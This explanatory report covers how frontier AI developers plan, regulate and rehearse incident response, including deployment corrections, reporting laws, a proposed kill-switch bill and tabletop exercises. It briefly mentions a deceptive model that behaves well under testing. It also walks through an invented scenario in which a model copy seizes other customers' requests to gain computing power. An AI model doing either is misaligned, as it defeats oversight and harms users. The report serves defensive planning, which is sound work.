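# Incident response planning and rehearsal at frontier AI developers

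## What an incident response plan for an AI model contains

An incident response plan sets out in advance who in an organisation will do what when something goes wrong. Banks, hospitals and companies that run computer networks have long kept such plans. Since 2023, researchers and governments have urged frontier AI developers to do the same. These are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train AI models among the most capable of their time. For them, an incident is an event in which a model, its misuse or a breach of its security causes or nearly causes serious harm. For example, a customer might get a model to help design a pathogen, or an intruder might copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Incident response means detecting such an event, containing it, repairing the fault and learning from it.

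The argument for incident response planning starts with the dangers that pre-release tests miss. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives several reasons to expect such misses. Test methods are young, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can check. Some dangers appear only outside the laboratory, where a model interacts with other software and hostile users, and some harms build slowly. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

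Models also change after release. Users connect them to new tools or find better ways to prompt them, and developers ship updates. These changes happen much faster than training a new base model, which takes months. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of prompts a customer can send each hour. This small commercial decision makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and someone soon uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government, which no test of the model before release would have covered.

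The general principle is defence in depth, which nuclear reactor engineers also follow. It means building several layers of protection and relying on no single one. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) used it in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* to look for gaps in the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. The gaps they found included monitoring and incident response after release.

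### Response, reporting and information sharing

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities, though people often use "incident response" for anything a company does or discloses after an accident. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

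Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. It is usually voluntary and takes place whether or not an accident has occurred. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It is normally one-way and required within a set time by a law or agreement. Incident response is the work of containing the event and recovering from it in real time, often with poor information. The developer's technical, legal and security staff lead it, and outside specialists or government agencies may join them.

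The three-way distinction matters because a developer can do well at one of these and badly at another. It could file every notice on time and still have nobody on shift with the authority to restrict a model. The Frontier Model Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report creates the capacity to respond, and says a reporting deadline can come too early if the report must include a finished analysis of the cause. The Forum prefers narrow definitions of a reportable incident, and its members have an interest in that because they would carry the reporting duties, but the three-way distinction holds regardless.

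### Five kinds of correction

A plan is of little use unless it specifies actions the developer can take. O'Brien and colleagues use "deployment correction" to mean a restriction that a developer puts on a model already in use, and they sort these corrections into five classes.

| Class | What the developer restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restriction | Who may use the model | Block the account of someone seeking pathogen designs |
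| Access frequency limit | How heavily anyone may use it | Cap the number of prompts per hour |
| Capability or feature restriction | What the model can do | Filter out text that resembles malware or a viral genome |
| Use case restriction | What customers may use it for | Ban applications where a failure could cause serious harm |
| Shutdown | Whether the model runs at all | Withdraw the model from the market, or cut power to its servers |

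Developers can combine these measures. The most useful combination is probably an allowlist, which lets approved users keep their access when everyone else loses it. A company can then cut off an unknown attacker without cutting off an emergency service. Shutdowns can also range from withdrawing one version from the market to destroying the model and its data.

Some corrections do less than their names suggest. One on the list is "removal of dangerous capabilities", but O'Brien and colleagues concede in a footnote that a common method, further training on human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability.

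### From preparation to follow-up

The corrections fit into a process with four phases. During the preparation phase, the developer traces each large-scale harm to specific weaknesses, builds the tools to restrict access, and writes the plan. It also agrees on a fallback with each customer who could not safely lose service. The fallback can be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

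Monitoring and analysis begin once the model is in use. The developer repeats its tests on updated versions, scans the model's inputs and outputs, and collects reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Staff then sort the alerts into real incidents, false alarms, and "benign positives", such as a security test that the company commissioned. They escalate serious cases, typically from an analyst to the head of the security team and then to the chief information security officer.

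Execution starts when staff confirm a serious incident. They alert the relevant agencies and other companies, judge the severity, apply the correction and switch critical customers to their fallbacks. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which fixes the cause. If a user is working with the model to design a dangerous pathogen, disabling the account may contain the harm. If the user has already circulated the design, it is too late to contain this case, but restricting the model to an allowlist may still stop others from doing the same. Remediation means changing the model so that it no longer gives such help, then checking that the change works and has broken nothing else.

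Recovery and follow-up cover returning the model to service, notifying and refunding customers, and reviewing why earlier checks missed the problem. The paper recommends an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has shown it can produce a catastrophe, ideally with outside testers involved. It also warns that many service contracts promise a minimum uptime, so a developer that has not written in exceptions could face pressure to restore a dangerous model to meet its obligations.

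### What the plan fixes in advance

The written plan lists the scenarios that call for a correction and the condition that triggers a response to each. It also lists the members of the response team, which should include lawyers, communications staff and outside experts as well as engineers. It assigns each person a role and specifies which decisions they can make.

O'Brien and colleagues give a sample entry for biological weapons. The trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a novel dangerous pathogen, or to design something harmless that draws on the same abilities. In response, the developer holds an emergency meeting and decides to limit the model to safety-critical users and return everyone else to the previous generation. The sample is more specific than a promise to "take appropriate action", but the response still begins with a meeting, and the entry does not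 name who has the authority to give the order there.

An incident response plan has to set out which actions are automatic and which need a person's decision. A filter has to block a pathogen recipe without waiting for human review, because the user would have the text before a reviewer finished reading it. Software faults can also do serious damage before people have time to meet. In 2012, one cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. But automatic rules cover only what their designers foresaw, so the plan also needs a way for people to act on cases that look dangerous but cross no threshold.

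A plan also sets how many people may act. Toyota gave workers on its production line an "Andon cord", which any of them could pull to stop the line, and Amazon later let customer support staff remove a product from sale in response to reports of defects. Giving more people the power to stop makes it less likely that a warning is lost before it reaches an executive, but it also makes needless stops more likely.

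Plans differ in how strongly they bind the company. Developers can build some responses into software. Otherwise, a plan can be a public commitment, a legal duty backed by penalties, or advice that executives may set aside during an incident.

O'Brien and colleagues make no recommendation on how to divide the authority, which they put outside their scope. This is a large omission. Listing scenarios is fairly easy compared with deciding who may withdraw a product that earns a lot of money, and a plan that is vague on this point leaves the hardest decision to be made during an incident, when it is most difficult to make well.

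### One invented incident, hour by hour

The last of the paper's three invented cases shows why the answers matter. A week after a company releases a general-purpose model with internet access, about 15% of requests between 1 and 2 a.m. get answers unrelated to the question, and the share rises to about 30% over the next hour. The cause is one copy of the model, which a user has asked to develop a universal antiviral. That copy has concluded that it needs more computing power and is hijacking other customers' requests to get it.

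Only about a tenth of the stray answers reach a person who can mark them unsatisfactory; the rest go straight into other software. An automatic rule suspends most access when answers marked unsatisfactory reach 3%. If that percentage counts all answers, people could flag at most 1.5% in the first hour, and the rule would trip only as the fault approached its 30% peak. The delay would come from the signal the company chose for its trigger, not from a mistake by anyone in the story.

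A small allowlist of essential users is exempt from the suspension, and they keep receiving stray answers. By 5 a.m. the security team has noticed that the hijacked requests all concern biology, confirmed with a few customers that they never sent them, and concluded that there has been a hack. The chief executive and the chief information security officer are asleep. The team's leader consults the playbook and finds that the level of risk and the unknown cause justify an emergency shutdown without further approval. The leader alerts contacts in government and at the companies that supply the computing power, then shuts the model down.

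The team learns only afterwards that the model itself was the intruder. The company then keeps the model offline, cancels further training of it, and does not bring back earlier models until it knows whether they could do the same. It also presses other developers to keep off the internet any existing models trained with more than 70% as much computing power, and to release no new ones, until someone can design a test for the behaviour. The scenario is invented, so it is unsurprising that the playbook covers it. It does illustrate the value of delegated authority, because the team stopped the model without knowing the cause and without waking anyone.

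### What the framework borrows

Very little of this is new, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They adapted their four phases from the 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST already recommended there that organisations have a plan, approved by senior management and reviewed at least once a year, and a policy that sets out levels of authority and when staff should escalate an incident.

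The agency has since replaced the guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The new edition explains that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and most were over within a day or two, so a separate team could work through a separate cycle and learn its lessons at the end. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. The new edition therefore replaces the cycle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Improvement is part of all six, and staff often share lessons as soon as they find them. The new edition also leaves out most of the old step-by-step instructions, because techniques change too fast for a fixed document.

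The AI framework is still usable. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever life cycle suits them, and the 2023 paper already described developers using monitoring results to update their understanding of the threats. However, its after-action review comes late for a company that updates its models continually.

O'Brien and colleagues think the work fits most naturally in a security operations centre, the team that watches a company's systems, typically around the clock. Such teams already read logs, gather intelligence on attackers and handle incidents. The analogy is weaker at the recovery stage. Nelson and colleagues describe restoring systems from clean backups, but a model whose training has given it a dangerous tendency may have no clean copy. The invented company above could not be sure that its earlier models were clean.

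Regulations in some other industries already require incident response plans. In finance, eCFR's *§ 314.4 Elements*, part of a federal rule on safeguarding customer information, requires a written plan that addresses seven things, including "clear roles, responsibilities, and levels of decision-making authority" and revision of the plan after an event. In health care, HHS's *What does the Security Rule require a covered entity to do* cites a standard on procedures for security incidents, and HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, reports that the regulator has confirmed these procedures must include a documented plan.

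The chemical industry is a weaker precedent. O'Brien and colleagues cite a rule that required high-risk plants to submit site security plans for federal approval. But CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states that Congress let the authority for that programme expire on 28 July 2023, two months before the paper appeared, and that the agency can no longer require plants to carry out their plans. Legislators have begun to write incident laws for AI, and any planning duties in those laws would also end if the laws expired.

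### When a correction is worth its cost

Some arithmetic shows why it helps to have many tools. Suppose a correction causes a loss C and would prevent a harm H that otherwise has probability p. Acting prevents an expected loss of pH, so a decision-maker who weighs only expected losses should act when pH > C, that is, when p > C/H.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an incident could cause $1 billion in harm. Limiting prompts, at a cost of $1 million in lost business, is worthwhile once the probability of harm passes 0.1%. A full shutdown that costs $50 million is worthwhile only above 5%. On this reasoning, a company that can only shut the model down should wait until the risk passes 5%, while a company that can also limit prompts can act at 0.1%, when the evidence is still weak.

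Gentler tools usually prevent less harm. If the throttle averts only half the expected harm, its threshold doubles to 0.2%. Moving on to a shutdown is worthwhile once the extra $500 million of harm averted, multiplied by p, exceeds the extra $49 million of cost, which happens when p is above 9.8%. So even under this more realistic assumption, throttling is the better choice when p is between 0.2% and 9.8%.

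The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. If only a tenth of the harm would fall on the developer, through lawsuits or lost reputation, a self-interested developer would not shut the model down until the chance of disaster reached 50%. Better tools would not narrow the gap between the developer's losses and the total harm, but liability or regulation might.

### Objections

In the example, a company that throttled its model whenever the risk just reached one in a thousand would respond to 999 false alarms for every disaster it prevented. Staff who see that many alarms stop believing them, and customers tire of the interruptions. O'Brien and colleagues propose a sliding scale, on which weak signals trigger less disruptive measures such as output filters and only strong ones lead to shutdown. They also recommend that companies log both false and missed alarms and recalibrate.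 This is sensible, but it depends on a record of past incidents to calibrate against, and they note that catastrophic risks from AI have no direct precedent.

Customers' dependence on a model is harder to deal with because it grows over time. Microsoft pulled its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before anyone had built much on either. Removing a model that thousands of businesses rely on could break their products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. The paper recommends contract terms that allow for corrections, mandatory fallbacks for critical uses, and early warning for the most exposed customers. In the example, a fallback that cut the cost of a shutdown from $50 million to $10 million would lower the threshold from 5% to 1%. O'Brien and colleagues admit that customers may sign a clause requiring a fallback and never build one.

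A careful company may also lose business to a less careful one that keeps selling. The paper's answers to this problem are thin. It suggests voluntary commitments, using the Frontier Model Forum to work out a common approach, and mutual insurance like that used by shipowners, which could cover part of the loss from withdrawing a model. It acknowledges that much remains to be solved. The Forum has since reported that its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and that they may use what they learn to strengthen their incident response plans. As the Forum describes it, the agreement governs what members share and how they use it, but a company that learns why a competitor withdrew a model can still keep selling its own.

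The framework is of almost no use against openly released models. Once a model's weights are published or stolen, anyone with a copy can run it, and no one can recall every copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scope and recommend that developers keep control of access. They add one partial remedy in an appendix. Large deployments need large data centres, so the companies that rent out computing power could help to identify a harmful deployment and switch it off, though this would miss small deployments.

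The framework also covers only models that customers already use, a limit that matters more now than it did in 2023. Most of its tools work at the point where customers connect. When a company runs a model only internally, in tests or to help with research, there are no outside accounts to block and no market to withdraw it from. The developer can still cut the model's power or limit its access to tools, but it needs triggers written for internal use, and it would not receive the customer complaints that gave the first warning in the case above.

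O'Brien and colleagues write more about training staff than about rehearsing the whole response. They say operators should train on likely and severe events, and on what to do when a problem fits no known category. They do not ask for a full exercise in which executives, engineers, lawyers and government contacts work through an incident together. Nelson and colleagues give such exercises their highest priority rating, partly because they prepare outside suppliers as well as staff. Even if training has taught a night shift leader which page of the playbook permits a shutdown, it takes an exercise to find out whether off-duty colleagues agree that it does.

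## What laws require and what developers have published

In a 2023 survey, 49 of 51 experts on AI risk (96.1%) agreed that AI companies should "have and practice implementing an emergency response plan", which might include switching systems off or restricting access. The survey, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate fifty safety practices, and 51 replied (55.4%). Of the 39 who rated an optional item on plans for security incidents such as cyberattacks, 38 (97.4%) agreed with it.

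The respondents were hand-picked, and their answers are opinions about what companies should do. About half worked at AI companies. They rated the emergency plan slightly higher than the average respondent did, so there is little sign of industry objection to the idea. But the item combined having a plan with practising it, so the answers don't show how many people would have supported drills on their own. The experts were less sure that companies should treat internal use like public release. Only 28 of 36 agreed, and just 10 of them agreed strongly. The laws that followed have done more about internal use than about drills.

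### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, which passed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four kinds: model tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materializes, a loss of control that injures people, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and update it every year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that the framework must outline how they respond to incidents.

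New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) describes the final version as closer to California's law than the original was, with some of the same key definitions but a much shorter reporting deadline.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Developers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply, and its safety and security chapter gives the details.

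| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary, but supports binding duties |
| What counts as an incident | Tampering or loss of control that harms people; a catastrophe; a model evading safeguards | Similar to California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious security breaches |
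| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Response plan | Published framework must outline incident response | Published safety framework | Processes for tracking incidents and possible corrective measures |
| Internal use | Reports must say if it was involved; regular risk summaries | Reports must say if it was involved | Covers the model's whole life cycle |
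| Rehearsal of the response | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The New York and California reporting deadlines are hard to compare because they start at different moments. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If a company notices something odd on 1 March and concludes on 20 March that it qualifies, its New York report is due on 23 March. California's 15 days start at discovery, which could mean either the first sign of trouble or the company's conclusion that it qualifies. The California report would be due on 16 March under the first reading and 4 April under the second. A good plan would therefore name the person who makes the determination and give that person a time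 limit.

Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious incident within a set number of days after learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harms.

All three texts are more precise about reporting than about response, and filing a report does not contain an incident. SB 53 comes closest to requiring a response plan, but a developer can outline its approach without naming anyone who is authorized to shut down a model.

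None of the three requires developers to rehearse. Digital Matters' *An AI Containment Plan Is Held to a Lower Bar* (2026) argues that AI developers are held to a lower standard than hosting and payment companies, which already face fixed deadlines and annual tests of their incident response. New York could be the first to close this gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the RAISE amendments give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department already requires banks and insurers to test their incident response plans at least once a year, so it has the experience to write a similar rule for AI developers if its new powers allow it.

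The laws have gone further on internal use. An SB 53 incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the same requirement in New York. California also receives developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. These provisions give the state some warning, but they do not specify how a developer should respond when a model misbehaves in the developer's own data centre.

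OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, a month after disclosing its own incident, the company asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. Digital Matters suggests that OpenAI may have drawn the right lesson from its incident, or may want to shape the rule before someone less friendly to the company does. In either case, the proposal would fill a gap, though it deals more with detection and security than with who decides how to respond to an incident.

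### Who can order a shutdown

A bill in the US Congress would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced it on 23 July 2026 in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It had not passed by 6 August, when Lieu argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that hacks by AI agents had made the bill more urgent.

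The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would have the Department of Homeland Security require large developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users, or suspend particular accounts. Developers would have 15 days to report a covered incident. The department would also have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase that echoes O'Brien and colleagues. The measures the bill lists for this framework, which also resemble theirs, are throttling, disabling a capability, suspension, shutdown, and moving customers to a backup system or an earlier model.

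Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to act after a covered incident. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The bill would settle whether a developer can stop a model and whether the government can make it do so, but not who inside the company decides before an order arrives.

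The bill's definitions set uneven thresholds for harm. Unintended behaviour by a model counts if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, but a model hiding a capability from a monitor counts even if it causes no harm. The bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, which leaves it unclear whether a test with effects outside the test environment would qualify. It also covers only companies that sell access to the technology in question and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Even a dangerous model may therefore fall outside the bill if its developer uses it only internally.

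The US government has already used export controls to force a developer to withdraw a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The suspension was temporary, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The case is useful to planners because it shows that a company may have to withdraw a model on someone else's timetable and for reasons that none of its own triggers cover.

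China's national emergency plan, which the State Council revised in 2025, lists AI security among the risks it covers. Under rules in force since November 2025, network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep emergency plans and critical infrastructure operators to hold regular drills, which is more than the three Western texts require of AI developers. But these rules are mostly about networks, and might not apply if a model gave dangerous help without a breach or outage. The Future of Life Institute credits the Chinese developer Z.ai with some meaningful infrastructure for incident response, but finds that none of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek has published a safety framework.

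### What developers have promised

Western developers have published more. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks from their models, and four joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which tests AI models. The policies rely heavily on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. A company can use these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards before release, but they are less useful for deciding how to respond when safeguards have failed.

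O'Brien and colleagues left open the question of who may stop a model, and it is still open at several companies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. At OpenAI, leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

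Somebody has to have the last word, so an executive override is not a flaw in itself, but it should not delay an emergency shutdown. A company could let its safety group suspend a model at once and leave the decision to restart it with the chief executive. If suspending the model also required the chief executive's agreement, the process would fail in the situation O'Brien and colleagues imagined, with the senior people asleep.

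Company policies have promised drills before. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year. The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 committed the company to exercises for incident scenarios, including a pause in training, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe failure of safeguards in a released model. Anthropic has since replaced that policy. The Future of Life Institute criticises the newer version 3.0 for walking back the company's commitments to pause, so at least the pause scenario no longer has the same promise behind it. The 2024 wording is evidence of what Anthropic intended at the time, and citing it as a current commitment to hold exercises would be a mistake.

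The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached dangerous capabilities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the finding as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. Developers can also rewrite their response plans. SB 53 requires them to publish such changes within 30 days, but this does not prevent them from weakening their commitments.

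On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines that cover operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This would extend planning to an earlier stage than the 2023 framework covered. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still working on a framework to codify the practices.

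### How outsiders have graded the plans

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a company survey up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts used this evidence to grade each company in six areas, covering 37 indicators in total, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

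These grades are weak evidence about incident response. None of the six areas is devoted to it, and the relevant indicators, such as incident reporting and the handling of past incidents, are grouped with many others. The method also penalises a company twice for skipping the survey, because the experts then have less information and because participation is itself one of the 37 indicators. The comments on decision authority are more useful than the letter grades because they identify a gap that a company could fix.

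Guidelight AI Standards assesses developers against a set of safety practices, one of which is having a containment plan describing what the company would do if a model escaped its control. In August 2026, it scored developers on this practice from 0 to 5, giving OpenAI 3, Google 2, xAI 1, and Anthropic and Meta 0. Digital Matters points out that some news coverage mistook these for overall scores. One criticism of Anthropic was that its August risk report never lists restricting a model's use as a possible response to misalignment. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "surprised by how little the AI companies have said" about handling an escape.

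The company that ranked first in July scored zero on containment in August. The two results are compatible because a company can test its models carefully and publish a good deal about them without explaining what it would do if one escaped. A customer or official who wants to know about incident response should not rely on a general safety grade.

### Secrecy, trust and liability

Guidelight read only public documents, so although it defines a score of 0 as "not implemented", its evidence can show only that a company has not published a plan. Guidelight acknowledges the difference, and several companies told it they have undisclosed measures. The companies may well be right to keep some of these private, because a list of exact triggers would help an attacker stay just below them, and a capable model with internet access could read the list too.

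A developer that hasn't published a containment plan may still have one, and how likely that is depends on how often developers with plans publish them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of developers have a plan and half of those publish it. Then 35% of all developers have an unpublished plan and 30% have none, so a developer that hasn't published a plan has a 54% chance of having one. If 90% of developers with plans published them, only 7% of all developers would have an unpublished plan, and the chance would fall to 19%.

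SB 53, which requires large developers to publish an outline of their incident response, had been in force for more than seven months when Guidelight released its scores. A score of zero could mean that a company had not complied. More likely, a company can satisfy the law with a general account of incident response that does not cover an escaped model.

Outsiders cannot rely on an unpublished incident response plan, even if it is excellent. A hospital that uses a model needs to know whether it will get a warning and a fallback, and an emergency official needs to know whom to call. Neither needs the secret parts of the plan. A developer could publish which roles have authority to restrict a model, what notice it will give customers, and when it held its last exercise, while telling an attacker almost nothing. The critics therefore have the better argument on this point, and it is a weak reply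 for a developer to say that it has measures it cannot discuss.

Companies also have a legal reason to say little. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held alongside their survey in 2023, participants listed liability among the obstacles to better practice, because plaintiffs could use a company's disclosures about risk as evidence against it. A response plan could be used the same way if, for example, a company promised to suspend a model within an hour and took six. SB 53 may add to the pressure, since it forbids developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks, and a more specific framework is easier to break.

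The concern is reasonable, but it is a reason for careful drafting more than for silence. A company with no plan also faces legal risk, because a plaintiff could call the absence negligent. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the kill-switch bill would create a similar exemption for nonpublic information that companies give to the federal government. Such exemptions keep a document from the press and competitors, though not necessarily from a court. California could extend this approach by having developers file their full response plans in confidence, as they already do with their summaries of risk from internal use. State officials could then check whether a plan names someone who can shut a model down, which outside graders cannot determine from a company's website.

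## What rehearsals have tested

The cheapest way to rehearse an incident response plan is a tabletop exercise. A facilitator describes an invented incident, and the participants explain what they would do as new facts arrive, without touching a real system. In the invented incident where a model hijacked other customers' requests, a tabletop would show whether the night shift leader, the lawyers and the chief executive all interpret the playbook the same way. It might also reveal that a hospital was missing from the allowlist.

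In a functional exercise, the facilitator simulates an incident while staff do their actual jobs, using the real phone lists, dashboards and approval forms. If the plan requires waking the chief information security officer at 4 a.m., someone places the call. This shows how long each step takes, which a tabletop discussion cannot.

In a live drill, the developer actually restricts a system. It might shut down a spare copy of a model, cap prompts for a few consenting customers, or move a hospital to its fallback for ten minutes. Only a live drill can show that a shutdown command misses some servers, or that a customer never built the fallback its contract requires. It can also cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent, since a hospital loses service if its fallback fails. Developers therefore have good reason to start with drills that use test copies and run during quiet hours.

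Live drills also have limits. When engineers shut down a spare copy at an agreed time, they learn that the command works, but not whether anyone would give the order at 4 a.m. with the company's main product at stake. A tabletop exercise with the executives who would make that decision tests this better.

### The nuclear model

US nuclear plants have held legally required emergency exercises for decades. Appendix E to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations requires plant operators to hold one every two years in front of official evaluators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Exercise Schedule* explains that the requirement extends to state, tribal and local governments. The commission licenses the plants, and its staff join about four full-scale exercises a year. A federal rule reproduced on the website CustomsMobile requires any state that has a commercial plant, or lies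 within the ten-mile emergency zone around one, to take full part in an exercise at least every two years.

The NRC evaluates the operator, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the off-site authorities and holds a public meeting. The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) contains the instructions for inspectors and allots 80 to 85 hours for each exercise. Inspectors concentrate on how the operator classifies the emergency, notifies the authorities, estimates the radiation dose and recommends measures to protect the public. The operator must notify the authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. If the notice is late because the operator let its call list go out of date, inspectors treat the delay as a failure to comply.

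The inspectors also test whether the operator can find its own faults. They withhold the weaknesses they found until the operator's managers have finished their own review, then compare the two. A weakness the operator missed may count against it as a separate failing. Inspectors also watch for exercise staff who prompt the participants, because a hint can hide a problem the exercise should have exposed.

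After a poor performance, the operator must correct the weaknesses, and inspectors check at later exercises whether they have recurred. If the exercise did not show that the operator could carry out its emergency plan, the NRC considers whether Appendix E requires a remedial exercise. The grounds include staff failing to demonstrate key skills, a scenario that never called for those skills, and a scenario the same staff had recently practised.

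Nuclear plant operators cannot easily skip an exercise. During the pandemic in 2020, the NRC set up a process for granting temporary exemptions, but plants still had to apply for them. The wider rules may loosen, however. In 2026 the NRC proposed making performance-based emergency planning available to all types of reactor. This approach sets the results operators must achieve and gives them more choice of method.

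AI regulators could copy much of this, including the outside evaluators, the timed tasks and the check on self-criticism. The two-year interval would be too long, because a developer may release several models in that time, each with different tools and customers. Joint exercises would also be harder to arrange, because a model's users may be spread across dozens of countries instead of being a fixed set of neighbours, as they are for a nuclear plant.

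### CISA's exercises and playbook

In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. The companies included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Palantir and Scale AI. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part. Anthropic and Google are not on CISA's published list of participants, but the list is incomplete, so they may have attended.

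The participants worked through a cyberattack involving an AI system and practised sharing information about it. CISA did not disclose the details at the time, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. A CISA official told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency work out whom to contact at each company in an AI incident, and had helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. This result was modest but useful, since the US government was still drawing up its first contact list for AI incidents in 2024. Nuclear inspectors mark operators down when their contact lists are out of date.

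Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers, hosted the second exercise at its San Francisco headquarters later that year. By its count, more than 90 experts from government, finance, technology companies and leading AI developers took part. This time they tested a draft of CISA's playbook for collaboration on AI security incidents. The participants included critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their own systems, so companies that depend on AI models, as well as those that make them, could judge whether the draft made sense.

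CISA has since released scenarios from the exercises. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims as exploring how companies and government could share information, examining how companies respond to an incident with several stages, finding weaknesses in response plans, and assessing what companies and government need from each other. The aims do not include testing whether a developer could restrict a model quickly, and they do not mention a model causing an incident without an attacker.

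Outsiders can learn what CISA asked participants in the AI exercises to do, but much less about how they performed or where they struggled. CISA published an after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), on another exercise held that year, but the AI exercises appear to have no public equivalent.

The finished playbook came out in January 2025. According to CISA, about 150 specialists contributed through the two exercises. The playbook asks companies to voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems to the agency, explains how, and describes what CISA may do with the information. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the playbook covers information sharing and has little to do with incident response.

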